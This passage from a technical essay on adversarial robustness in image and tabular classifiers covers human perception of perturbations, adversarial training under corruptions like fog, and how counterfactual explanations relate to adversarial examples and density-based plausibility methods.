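In the digit study, all the participants agreed on the labels of 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on each of the other two. When 88% of the digits edited by hand got a new label, it was therefore because edits within the perturbation limit had changed what people saw, not because people were careless.

Smaller changes can do this too. Tramèr and colleagues describe earlier work in which a pattern limited to 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, while random noise of the same size was meaningless to people. In another study they cite, perturbations of 25/255 reliably caused people to mislabel CIFAR-10 images. People and networks both respond far more to some directions of change than to others, but the directions differ, which is why most attacks on networks don't change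 the labels people give.

Noticing a perturbation is different from changing one's mind about what an image shows. Redgrave and Czajka's participants judged whether someone had tampered with a bird photograph, not which bird it showed. RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research institute, informally compared the two responses in an account of its 2019 work on attacks that change an image only in broad, smooth patterns. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the patterns were plainly visible, but a picture of a standing woman still looked like a standing woman. The researchers inspected examples and did not run a controlled test, so the comparison does not measure how often people change their minds.

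A perturbation can therefore be visible without affecting human judgement, or it can change the label. It belongs in a different row of the table only if it changes the label.

### Whether robustness to one brings robustness to the other

In 2019, Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five levels of severity. The table gives some of the two networks' accuracies.

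| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| All corruptions, average | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Glass blur, average | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Impulse noise, average | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Fog, average | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% |
| Low contrast, average | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Low contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% |

The last pair of figures is for low contrast, though people sometimes cite it as the result for fog. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, since accuracy fell by 32 points in the densest fog, compared with 30 for low contrast.

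Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how one averages the results. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar comparison, in which adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%. But adversarial training was 8% worse than ordinary training on a standard score that divides a network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's error rate on the same corruption, then averages the ratios. Fog accounts for much of the difference, because the error rate there rose from 10% to 27%, an increase of only 17 percentage points but a ratio of 2.7.

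Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 96.3% to 87.3%, so fog does not explain all of the loss. But fog lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by almost 15 points relative to its clean accuracy, compared with only 6 points for the ordinary network.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Noise has proportionally much more high-frequency content than natural images do, and many kinds of blur remove high frequencies. Fog and low contrast mainly affect low frequencies. If adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse structure, it should improve performance on noisy and blurred images and worsen it on foggy ones.

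They tested this in 2019 by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 norm of 4. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. When they added noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

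Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images containing "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. Accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%, when it should have risen if frequency were the whole explanation. They suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because natural images depend on them so heavily. Another possible reason, based on the scene-parameter description, is that fog noise does not correspond to any weather setting. Real fog fades each object according to its distance and follows the layout of the scene.

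Training on more varied image changes helped more. AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations learned to improve accuracy on clean images, raised average accuracy on the corrupted images to 86% and accuracy in fog from 90% to 95%. The researchers had first removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the comparison fair.

These results fit the features account best, because a network that gives up fine detail for coarse structure would gain accuracy on some corruptions and lose it on others. If perturbations and fog tested the same weakness, adversarial training should have helped with both, and if perturbations had nothing in common with corruptions, it should not have improved accuracy on noise and blur so much. The worst-case-shift view is also consistent with the results, since a guarantee inside a small ball implies nothing about fog far outside it, but it did not predict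 which corruptions would reduce accuracy after adversarial training.

Robust accuracy has improved since then. In 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison exceeded 70%. The 2019 fog figures come from an older network and may not apply to these newer ones.

Recent theory also suggests that the trade-off is not universal. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a shift in which a misleading cue no longer predicts the correct label. For example, a classifier trained on photographs in which most water birds appear in front of water may learn to recognise the background, then fail on a water bird in a forest. Earlier work had found that adversarial training can increase reliance on such cues.

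Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified version of adversarial training on data with two features. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious feature agrees with it in only a fraction ζ of the examples. The researchers fit a linear classifier to the clean data, perturb the data to fool it, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then test the second classifier on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

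A rough calculation shows why the result can go either way. Suppose the core and spurious features each average 2 in the direction of the class they indicate. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, its average in the direction of the true label is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2, or 1. An attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.5 moves both features by 0.5 towards the wrong class. The core feature falls by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, while the spurious one falls by half, from 1 to 0.5. Training on the perturbed data can therefore make a classifier rely more on the core feature.

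At 95% agreement, the spurious feature starts at 1.8 and loses 28% of its strength, hardly more than the core feature loses, so the benefit nearly disappears. If the core feature is also harder to detect and starts at only 1, it loses half its strength, and the attack pushes the classifier towards the background. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, who found that L-infinity perturbations improved robustness when the data had moderate bias, and also under strong bias if the core feature was easy enough to learn.

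The experiments used synthetic data with Gaussian features, and standard adversarial training on the same kind of data gave matching results. Real photographs contain many overlapping cues of unknown strength, so it is hard to predict which case applies.

### The probability that a natural change flips the answer

Adversarial robustness measures the distance to the nearest error. For someone worried about fog or faulty sensors, the more relevant quantity is how often ordinary disturbances cause an error. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, propose measuring this directly for each prediction. For an input x, they describe the disturbances x′ that could naturally occur there by a probability distribution, then define

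P = probability that f(x + x′) ≠ f(x)

The robustness of the prediction is 1 − P. The distribution can differ between inputs, since a thermometer may be less accurate in the cold, for instance. Estimating P takes three steps:

1. Write a program that generates realistic disturbances for this input.
2. Draw many of them. Scher and Trügler used 10,000 in their tests.
3. Apply the classifier to each disturbed input and count how often the answer differs from the original one.

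Suppose a classifier predicts fog whenever the humidity is above one threshold and the wind speed is below another. The measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. On Monday, the humidity is one standard deviation of its error above its threshold, and the wind speed is far below its own. Only an error in humidity can flip the forecast, and the probability of a flip, P, is 15.9%. On Tuesday, the humidity is again one standard deviation above its threshold, but the wind speed is only one standard deviation below its own. Each measurement has an 84.1% chance of staying on the same side of its threshold, so both do with a probability of 0.8413², or 70.8%, and P is 29.2%.

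The nearest input with a different forecast is at a distance of 1 on both days, so the two forecasts are equally robust by a distance-based measure. That measure doesn't account for the two ways Tuesday's forecast could go wrong, or for differences in sensor accuracy. If a better instrument halved the error in humidity, Monday's P would fall to 2.3%, but the threshold would be just as far away in percentage points of humidity.

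Scher and Trügler applied the method to real fog forecasts for the airport in Graz, Austria. A small neural network used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility would be below 10 km. The weather data included ten alternative estimates for each hour, so the researchers could realistically estimate how errors in the variables were correlated. P was almost zero for many forecasts and never above 50%. They could not have learned this from the distance to the nearest adversarial example. On two small standard datasets, P and this distance ranked individual predictions differently.

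Scher and Trügler say that the method works only with a few input variables, because exploring a high-dimensional space would take too many samples. That seems too pessimistic about sampling. If the true P is 1%, then 10,000 draws estimate it with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, whether there are ten variables or 3,072. The harder problem with images is the first step, because nobody can write down a realistic distribution over changes to thousands of pixels. Scene parameters could help, because an engineer who knows how often each density of fog occurs at a junction could draw densities instead of pixel changes, if she can produce the corresponding images.

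The measure also ignores the true label, so a classifier that always answers "stop sign" would get a perfect score. Scher and Trügler left the label out deliberately, because in many applications nobody can check whether a prediction was right. An insurer whose model rejects a customer may want to show that slightly different inputs would not have changed the decision, even if the decision is open to dispute.

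The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about perturbed images. An ordinary network may have a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255 and still have a P close to zero under ordinary sensor noise. Which measure matters more depends on how likely attacks are, as in Vandenburgh's argument about trust.

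## Whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing

A refused loan applicant looking for a counterfactual explanation and an attacker looking for an adversarial example to fool an image classifier can run the same search for a nearby input with a different output. Researchers disagree about whether the results are the same kind of thing. Those who think they differ disagree about whether the difference lies in how distance is measured, what the inputs mean to people, or whether the model's new answer is wrong.

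### A counterfactual by another name

DeepFool, an attack from 2016, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class. Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name". They describe a counterfactual as the "closest possible world" with a different outcome, borrowing the phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's account, "if S had happened, Q would have happened" is true when Q holds in the world most like ours in which S happened. For the applicant, this is the world most like hers in which the bank approves her application. With the right measure of distance, finding that world is the same task as finding the smallest change to her record. Wachter and colleagues welcomed the overlap because attack researchers had already developed fast search methods.

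Wachter and colleagues saw two practical differences between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Standard attacks measure distance in ways that favour tiny changes to many variables, while an explanation should change only a few. Perturbed images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. They concluded that counterfactuals could not reliably explain image classifiers until researchers better understood the structure of natural images.

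Neither difference fully separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples. The search that Wachter and colleagues ran on law students' records returned impossible values for race, so a counterfactual can also describe an impossible world. A better distance measure might not separate the two for images. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) points out that many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals. Any distance measure that matched human judgement would still place them close together, so the search would still find them.

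### The linear case

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the two kinds of search mathematically. The simplest case is a model that computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and approves an application when the score reaches zero. With squared Euclidean distance, the counterfactual search minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ|x′ − x|²

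where s is the target score. Here λ multiplies the distance. In the original version by Wachter and colleagues it multiplied the error, so lowering λ here has the same effect as raising it there. The solution takes four steps:

1. Let δ = x′ − x be the change, and let m = s − f(x) be the amount by which the score has to rise. The score rises by w·δ, so the objective becomes (w·δ − m)² + λ|δ|².
2. Any part of δ at right angles to w adds length without changing the score. The best δ is therefore a multiple of w, which we can write as a·w.
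3. Substituting this gives (a|w|² − m)² + λa²|w|².
4. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = m/(λ + |w|²).

The counterfactual step is therefore

δ = m·w/(λ + |w|²)

DeepFool takes the shortest step to the boundary, −f(x)·w/|w|². If the target score is zero, m equals −f(x), and the counterfactual step approaches the DeepFool step as λ goes to 0.

Suppose w = (3, 4) and the applicant's score is −5, so |w|² is 25. The DeepFool step is 5 × (3, 4)/25, or (0.6, 0.8), which raises the score to exactly 0. When λ is 25, the counterfactual step is half as long and leaves the score at −2.5. When λ is 0.01, the score ends at −0.002.

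Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the two steps are exactly equal when λ = |w|²/(|w|² − 1), but their proof drops a factor of 1/λ, and the steps coincide only in the limit. In the example, that λ is about 1.04, and the counterfactual step would leave the score at −0.2.

They also analysed an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which weighs the model's loss against the size of the change. In the linear case its step is c·w, where the attacker sets c. This step matches the DeepFool step when c is m/|w|², which is 0.2 in the example.

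The agreement depends on using the same distance. Wachter and colleagues recommended summing absolute changes, scaled by each feature's spread. If both features have the same spread, the smallest change that raises the score by 5 is 1.25 in the second feature and none in the first. An attacker who used that distance would get the same answer.

A neural network's decision boundary is usually curved, so DeepFool has to repeat its step, making a new linear approximation each time. Pawelczyk and colleagues also used linear approximations to calculate how far apart counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples could be for networks. Experiments are needed to find out how similar they are in practice.

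### How far the methods agree in practice

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this in 2021 on three datasets. Adult covers 48,842 people and is used to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 criminal defendants and concerns release on bail, and German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. They trained a logistic regression (a linear model) and a small neural network on each dataset, then searched for changes that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one.

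They compared two explanation methods with three attacks. The explanation methods were the search by Wachter and colleagues and C-CHVAE, which searches the compressed code of an autoencoder. The attacks were DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the "natural adversarial example" method, which also searches the code of a generative model. For each pair of methods, they ranked the features by how each method had changed them and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship. The table gives the averages for the neural networks.

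| Attack | Search by Wachter and colleagues, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | Search by Wachter and colleagues, Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Natural adversarial example | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues report that methods that follow gradients in the original features agreed closely with one another, as did methods that search a compressed code, with correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 within each family. Correlations between the families were lower, falling to 0.52 for C-CHVAE and the Carlini–Wagner attack with logistic regression on German Credit. How a method searches therefore predicted its results better than whether its inventors meant it as an explanation or an attack.

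A rank correlation ignores the size of a change. In the linear example, the steps (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) rank the two features identically, but only the second reaches the boundary. A more important limitation is that the researchers let every feature change to make the comparison with attacks fair. A bank explaining a refusal would usually hold age and race fixed, while a dishonest applicant could change only what the bank does not check. With those restrictions, the two searches could give quite different answers.

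### The same search on the manifold

Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the objectives can be identical for the methods that search a compressed code. Let the encoder I turn an input x into a code z, let the decoder G turn a code back into an input, and let h be the label the model assigns.

- C-CHVAE looks for the smallest change δ to the code such that h(G(z + δ)) ≠ h(x).
- The natural adversarial example method looks for the code z̃ closest to z such that h(G(z̃)) ≠ h(x).

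Writing z̃ as z + δ turns the second problem into the first. The proof assumes that both methods use the same encoder and decoder and that C-CHVAE holds no protected features fixed. The researchers also used the same autoencoder for both methods in their tests, so the correlations of 0.98 and 1.00 partly result from that setup. These correlations show that the methods behave as the proof predicts, but they are not independent evidence that attacks and explanations usually coincide.

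The proof does show that a change can stay on the data manifold and still be adversarial. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to come from a possible world, but an attacker can impose the same requirement on adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues had already found misclassified inputs on the manifold in 2018.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) presents an explanation method that encodes an image, then adjusts the code along the gradient until the decoded image gets the desired score. Goldwasser and Hooker describe the result as essentially an adversarial example on the data manifold. On handwritten digits, their search turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong. Starting from a 6 that the network had misclassified as a 0, it lengthened the stroke at the top left until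 the network classified the image as a 6.

An engineer can learn something about how a network classifies digits from both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. But the search for a counterfactual stops as soon as the network's score is high enough, so it would return an adversarial example if the network switched to "9" while the picture still looked like a 4 to a person.

### Whether the inputs mean anything

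In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) accept that the two searches are formally equivalent. They ask why the result is a helpful explanation in one case and a baffling failure in the other, and reject both answers that Wachter and colleagues gave.

Their reply about distance uses an attack that changes a single pixel. In 2019, other researchers had found that for most images, changing one pixel was enough to make a network choose at least one other class. Such a change is as sparse as possible and visible to people, but it does not explain anything.

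Browne and Swift answer the claim that adversarial images belong to impossible worlds by noting that people have printed such images, photographed them with low-quality cameras and still fooled the model. They grant that exactly the right noise is unlikely to arise by chance, but point out that people live among manipulated images and someone can put an adversarial one there on purpose. This counts against the claim, though most clearly for patterns on physical objects.

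Browne and Swift argue that the difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples is whether the input's dimensions mean anything to people. Income, grades and body-mass index do, but the redness of one pixel does not. A counterfactual that changes only a job candidate's race explains a hiring model's decision without justifying it, and gives a reason to reject the decision. Mathematically, a list of incomes and ages is no different from a list of pixel values, so a better search for counterfactuals cannot make individual pixels meaningful.

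They suggest that counterfactuals could instead refer to a network's internal values, if these had meanings. For example, an explanation might be that the network would have answered "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. In 2020, few neurons had such clear meanings. Researchers had found one, for example, that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis used in 2025, are a later attempt to break a network's internal values into more interpretable parts.

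Freiesleben gives an example that doesn't fit this account. A loan applicant claims to have two more pets than she does, and the model approves the loan. She has tricked the model by changing a feature that everyone understands. He also cites image counterfactuals that seem meaningful even though their makers did not interpret the network's internal values. The meaning of the dimensions helps determine whether a result can serve as an explanation, but not whether it is an attack.

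### Whether the new answer is wrong

Freiesleben's main criterion is misclassification. He defines the terms for a classifier f and an original input x:

- an alternative is any input x′ that gets a different label, f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- a counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x;
- an adversarial is an alternative within a distance ε of x whose new label differs from its own true label.

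A counterfactual explanation is then a presentation of a counterfactual that people can understand, and an adversarial example is a depiction of an adversarial.

Suppose doctors define a fever as 38.0°C or more, but a model that takes thermometer readings to one decimal place predicts a fever at 37.8 or more. For a patient at 37.5 and an ε of 1 degree, 37.8 is the counterfactual. It is also adversarial, because the model predicts a fever where there is none. A reading of 37.9 is adversarial too, but it is not the counterfactual, since 37.8 is closer to 37.5. A reading of 38.1 is neither, because the model classifies it correctly and 37.8 is closer.

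If the model's threshold were 38.2, the counterfactual for the same patient would be 38.2, which the model classifies correctly. This patient would have no adversarial readings, although the model would still misclassify 38.0 and 38.1. A search starting from a patient at 38.3 would find those errors.

With a threshold of exactly 38.0, the model would always be right, so it would have no adversarials from any starting point, but it would still have counterfactuals. This is a small version of Freiesleben's argument that the two are not the same thing, because a model can have one without the other. He imagines an image classifier that gives the true label to every input that has one. Starting from a picture of a 3, the search might find a similar-looking 9, which would be a counterfactual. But no change could fool the classifier, so it would have no adversarials.

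His second, less important criterion is closeness. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, because a more distant one can include changes that made no difference. If an applicant hears that she would have got the loan with a higher income and a different gender, she may conclude that gender mattered even if the higher income alone would have been enough. An attacker has no such reason to stop at the nearest point, and perturbations that go further past the boundary often transfer better to other models.

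Freiesleben concludes that adversarials can be seen as a special case of counterfactuals, namely misclassified ones that may be further away from the original input. This is only loosely true under his own definitions. The reading of 37.9 is an adversarial but not a counterfactual, so neither class strictly contains the other.

Other authors distinguish the two by purpose. According to *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025), people make adversarial examples to harm a model and counterfactual examples to understand it. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, adds that attackers often want a confident error far beyond the decision boundary and rarely consider the data manifold or whether a person could carry out the change. Freiesleben, however, argues that these preferences depend on the user. An applicant may want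 a counterfactual to help her cheat, and an attacker may want realistic inputs because they are harder to notice. He thinks a definition should classify an input the same way regardless of who uses the input.

Misclassification also helps explain why the same search tends to produce explanations for loan records and attacks for images. Image classes are far apart and training pictures cover a tiny part of the space between them, so the closest input with a different label probably lies where the network had little training data and is unreliable. In records with only a few features, the relationships between features are simpler, and models often extrapolate better. Researchers also add constraints that keep counterfactual records close to real ones. This explanation assumes that sparse data cause the errors, which is close to the off-manifold view. Freiesleben himself thinks that networks'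 reliance on non-robust features also contributes.

Freiesleben's distinction is compatible with the equivalence proof because neither objective includes the true label. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared searches for a changed prediction, which is the weakest of the three definitions of an adversarial example that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list. Under that definition, any counterfactual close enough to the original is adversarial. Freiesleben also requires the new prediction to be wrong, which has to be checked against the true label after the search.

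Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, instead distinguish the two by the size of the change. During training, their method searches from training examples towards other classes. It treats unfinished counterfactuals with small changes as adversarial examples and trains the model to resist them. It compares finished counterfactuals with real members of the target class and penalises the model for the difference. A single search can therefore produce an adversarial example partway through and a counterfactual at the end. The researchers report that this made counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible and improved robustness to attacks.

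Separating counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by the size of the change is practical because nobody has to label the new inputs. This method gives the same result as Freiesleben's criterion when the model's answer has changed, the original answer was right, and no change within the size limit alters the true label. Tramèr and colleagues showed that the last condition can fail when the limit is large.

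### Inputs without a true label

Freiesleben's definition applies only to inputs that have a true label. An image of static has none, so it would not count as an adversarial example even if a network classified it as a cat with high confidence. This restriction matters more for loan decisions, because decisions of this kind are the main use of counterfactual explanations.

Browne and Swift distinguish predictions that one can check, such as "this is a picture of a tennis ball", from decisions about loans, jobs or bail. They argue that the algorithm's output wholly determines what happens in such decisions, and that there is no truth independent of the decision. If so, a loan model could never have adversarial examples in Freiesleben's sense.

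This claim seems too strong for a model that predicts whether people will repay. Past borrowers' repayment records provide true labels. But the bank never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid, let alone whether she would have repaid with an income of £45,000. These cases may have true labels too, but nobody can observe them. The bank therefore often can't tell whether a counterfactual it gives her is also an adversarial example. The pets example has the same problem, because approving that loan is a mistake only if the applicant would not have repaid it.

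Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels can be unknown or hard to obtain, and he suggests using causal knowledge instead. If a model classifies an input correctly, and changing only features that do not affect the real outcome flips its prediction, the new prediction must be wrong because the true label has not changed. For example, owning more pets does not make someone more likely to repay a loan. If adding pets to a correctly classified application flips the prediction, the bank can tell that the new prediction is wrong without obtaining a label for the changed application.

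Causal knowledge removes the need to label the changed input, but the bank still has to know that the original refusal was correct. If the applicant would have repaid, the two invented pets lead the model to the right answer for a bad reason. This reveals a flaw in the model, but the changed input isn't misclassified.

Freiesleben also notes that a full causal model is rarely available and that it may not make sense to describe causal relationships between individual pixels. He thinks partial knowledge would often be enough, as it is in the pet example.

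Defining adversarial examples by the size of the change avoids the need for labels but can give odd results. If an applicant's income is £500 below what the model requires, a very small change flips the decision. Under this definition that change would be adversarial, even though any model with a threshold has such cases and the threshold may be reasonable.

The bank may find it more useful to distinguish changes that also affect repayment from changes that affect only the model's decision. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers trick their own models when they issue counterfactual explanations. An applicant told to raise her income may become better able to repay, while one told about the pets learns something true about the model and how to get a loan by changing only what she writes on the form.

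## Keeping counterfactuals plausible with density and generative models

Suppose a bank's model approves applicants whose income is high enough and ignores their savings. Income and savings follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An applicant who is average in both needs an income of 2 to get the loan, so the closest counterfactual raises her income to 2 and leaves her savings at 0. But people with an income of 2 have savings of about 1.8 on average, so hardly anyone has that combination of income and savings.

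The squared Mahalanobis distance, M², measures how unusual a person is, taking the correlation into account. For an income of a, savings of b and a correlation of ρ,

M² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Raising income alone, to (2, 0), gives an M² of 4/0.19, or about 21. Raising both, to (2, 1.8), gives 0.76/0.19, or 4. The second change is longer (2.69 compared with 2), but its result has about 5,000 times the probability density, because density is proportional to e^(−M²/2). About one person in seven is at least as unusual as the second result, compared with about one in 37,000 for the first.

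Many researchers therefore require a counterfactual to resemble real data. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol et al., 2019) gives two reasons. First, people may be unable to follow the advice, as when an insurer tells a severely disabled applicant to do more sport. Second, classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, so an applicant who follows the advice may get a loan because of an unreliable prediction and then default.

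### Density thresholds

The most direct method sets a minimum density. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, define a plausible counterfactual as the solution to

minimise d(x, x′), subject to h(x′) = y′ and p(x′) ≥ δ

Here h gives the model's label, y′ is the label the applicant wants, p is the data density in that class, and δ is the lowest density that counts as plausible. Someone has to choose δ and estimate p from the training data.

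For simplicity, the loan example uses the density of all applicants as p and a δ that admits the 95% of them whose M² is at most 6. An applicant with an income of 2 then needs savings of at least 1.18 to meet this threshold, so the counterfactual is (2, 1.18), at a distance of 2.32. It includes higher savings even though the model ignores savings, which could mislead the applicant about why they were refused.

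Real data rarely follow a single Gaussian, and a realistic density estimate can make the search slow. Artelt and Hammer simplify it in four steps:

1. Fit a mixture of m Gaussians to the data in the target class.
2. Replace the density of the mixture with that of its largest component at each point. This is never more than the true mixture density and never less than 1/m of it.
3. Turn the threshold into a limit on distance. A component's density is at least δ exactly when the Mahalanobis distance from its centre is small enough, which confines x′ to an ellipsoid.
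4. Find the closest point with the target label in each ellipsoid, and keep the closest of these.

Ellipsoids are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points. For linear models and decision trees, convexity makes each search fast and ensures it finds the best solution. The result always meets the threshold under the fitted mixture, but the mixture may fit the data poorly.

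In 2020, Artelt and Hammer tested the constraint on five small datasets. The table gives median results for a linear classifier, with log-densities from a separate density estimate.

| Dataset | Log-density, no constraint | Log-density, with constraint | Distance, no constraint | Distance, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | −34.6 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Digits | −164.0 | −112.4 | 36.7 | 110.1 |
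| Wine | −82.3 | −37.6 | 5.2 | 49.6 |
| Breast cancer | −46.5 | −27.0 | 33.3 | 81.5 |
| House prices | −39.5 | −38.1 | 5.0 | 9.5 |

Density rose in every case, but so did distance. Distance grew almost tenfold for the wine data, and for house prices it nearly doubled with little gain in density.

Without the density constraint, most of the digit counterfactuals looked like adversarial examples, because the original digit was still recognisable and the requested one was not. With it, most looked like the requested digit. The constrained digits were also almost the same for the linear classifier and a decision tree. Artelt and Hammer explain this similarity with a theorem. If a classifier makes no errors, it assigns the target label to every point with enough density in the target class, so the condition h(x′) = y′ can be dropped. The counterfactual then depends only on the data and is the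 same for every perfect classifier. A strict threshold can thus produce an explanation that reflects the data much more than the particular model.

Density is also hard to estimate when there are many features. If records are spread evenly, a box that covers half the range of each of ten features contains about one record in 1,000. With 20 features, it contains about one in a million. A bank with 1,000 past applicants would have no records in most of these 20-feature boxes, and its density estimates for the empty ones would depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Artelt and Hammer compressed four of their five datasets before estimating density, and left high-dimensional data to future work.

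A threshold also excludes people who are rare but real. In the tests, δ was the median density of the training data in the target class, so about half of the real members of that class fell below it. The fitted distribution can make this worse. Suppose 1% of the bank's applicants are newly qualified surgeons, whose income averages 2 and savings average 0, with the same spread and correlation as everyone else. A mixture with a component for the surgeons would make (2, 1.8) only 13 times as likely as (2, 0). A single Gaussian fitted to the other applicants would still give a ratio of 5,000 and rule out a change to (2, 0), even though that point is typical of the surgeons.

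### Outlier scores as filters

Some methods check whether a candidate is an outlier without estimating a density. One simple score is the candidate's average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the training data, which *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) lists among the common measures. The Local Outlier Factor compares this kind of distance with the neighbours' distances to their own neighbours. If a candidate is 0.5 from its neighbours and they are 0.1 from theirs, its score is about 5, whereas a typical record scores about 1. Because the comparison is local, a small group can count as normal even if it is sparser than the majority.

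Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, use this score as a hard filter. Their method is for a bank that rents its model from another company and pays for each query. It fits a statistical approximation f to the answers received so far, then chooses the next query by looking for a low value of

d(x, x′) + λ|f(x′) − 0.5| + β·g(x′ − x) + l(x′)

The second term draws the search to the decision boundary, where f is 0.5, and λ grows over time. The third term penalises changes to many features. The last term is zero if the outlier score is below a threshold and infinite otherwise.

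An infinite penalty guarantees that no accepted candidate exceeds the threshold. But it treats a candidate just over the threshold the same as an absurd one, so it gives the search no direction. The score also depends on the distance measure and the number of neighbours used. If a group has fewer members than that number, some of their neighbours will come from outside the group, and the members can look like outliers.

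de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P²CE*, use an isolation forest instead. This is a collection of decision trees that split the data again and again until each record is nearly alone. Unusual records take fewer splits to isolate, so a short path through the trees indicates an outlier.

P²CE searches a grid of possible changes. With ten values for each of ten features, the grid has ten billion combinations, so the algorithm builds changes one feature at a time and abandons a branch if:

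- a solution it has already found is at least as good on every measure of cost;
- the branch changes too many features;
- no further change on the branch seems able to flip the decision;
- the features fixed so far make the record an outlier whatever values the rest take.

When the algorithm reaches a record that flips the decision, it keeps that record only if it is not an outlier. Filtering during the search gives different results from removing outliers at the end, because an outlier left in the search could displace a plausible record that requires slightly larger changes.

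The third test relies on estimates of how much each feature contributes to the prediction. If the estimates are wrong, P²CE can abandon a branch that contains a good solution. The grid also limits how close a counterfactual can be to the original input, although de Oliveira and colleagues point out that advice to earn 998 more is no better than advice to earn 1,000 more.

### Paths through dense data

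A counterfactual can resemble real people and still be hard to reach from the applicant's current position. FACE therefore searches for a path through dense data, minimising the path's length with each part weighted by a function of the density there, such as −log p. If densities lie between 0 and 1, a step of length 1 has a weighted length of 0.69 where the density is 0.5 and 4.6 where it is 0.01. A detour through the denser region therefore has a shorter weighted length even if it is six times as long.

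Poyiadzi and colleagues approximate the best path with a graph:

1. Make each training record a point in the graph.
2. Connect two records if they are within a distance ε of each other, and leave out connections that would require an impossible change.
3. Give each connection a cost, namely its length multiplied by the weight at its midpoint. One can also use the distances between neighbours, which avoids estimating the density.
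4. Mark as possible targets all records that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in dense enough regions.
5. Use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the cheapest route from the applicant to a target.

The counterfactual and every step on the path to it are real records. When Poyiadzi and colleagues applied this method to handwritten digits in 2019, the path from a 0 to an 8 went through a series of gradually changing zeros.

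The result depends heavily on ε. On a small artificial dataset, connecting each record to at most two neighbours within a distance of 0.25 produced no counterfactual. Four neighbours within 0.35 produced a good one, and ten within 0.80 produced a bad one, because long connections can jump across empty regions. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) notes that a small ε follows the data more accurately but leaves people in sparse regions, including any underrepresented population, without advice.

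Dataset size is another limitation. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a widely used implementation stores a value for every pair of records, so its users search only a sample of the data. The full table for the 48,842 people in the Adult dataset would have about 2.4 billion entries. Sampling makes the data sparser, which again affects small groups most. Artelt and Hammer also object that, where data are sparse, a method restricted to existing records may have to choose a distant one.

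A dense path also consists of different people observed at one time. It shows that people exist at each stage between the applicant and the target, but not that anyone has moved from one stage to the next. Poyiadzi and colleagues left comparing the suggested changes with the changes people really make for future work.

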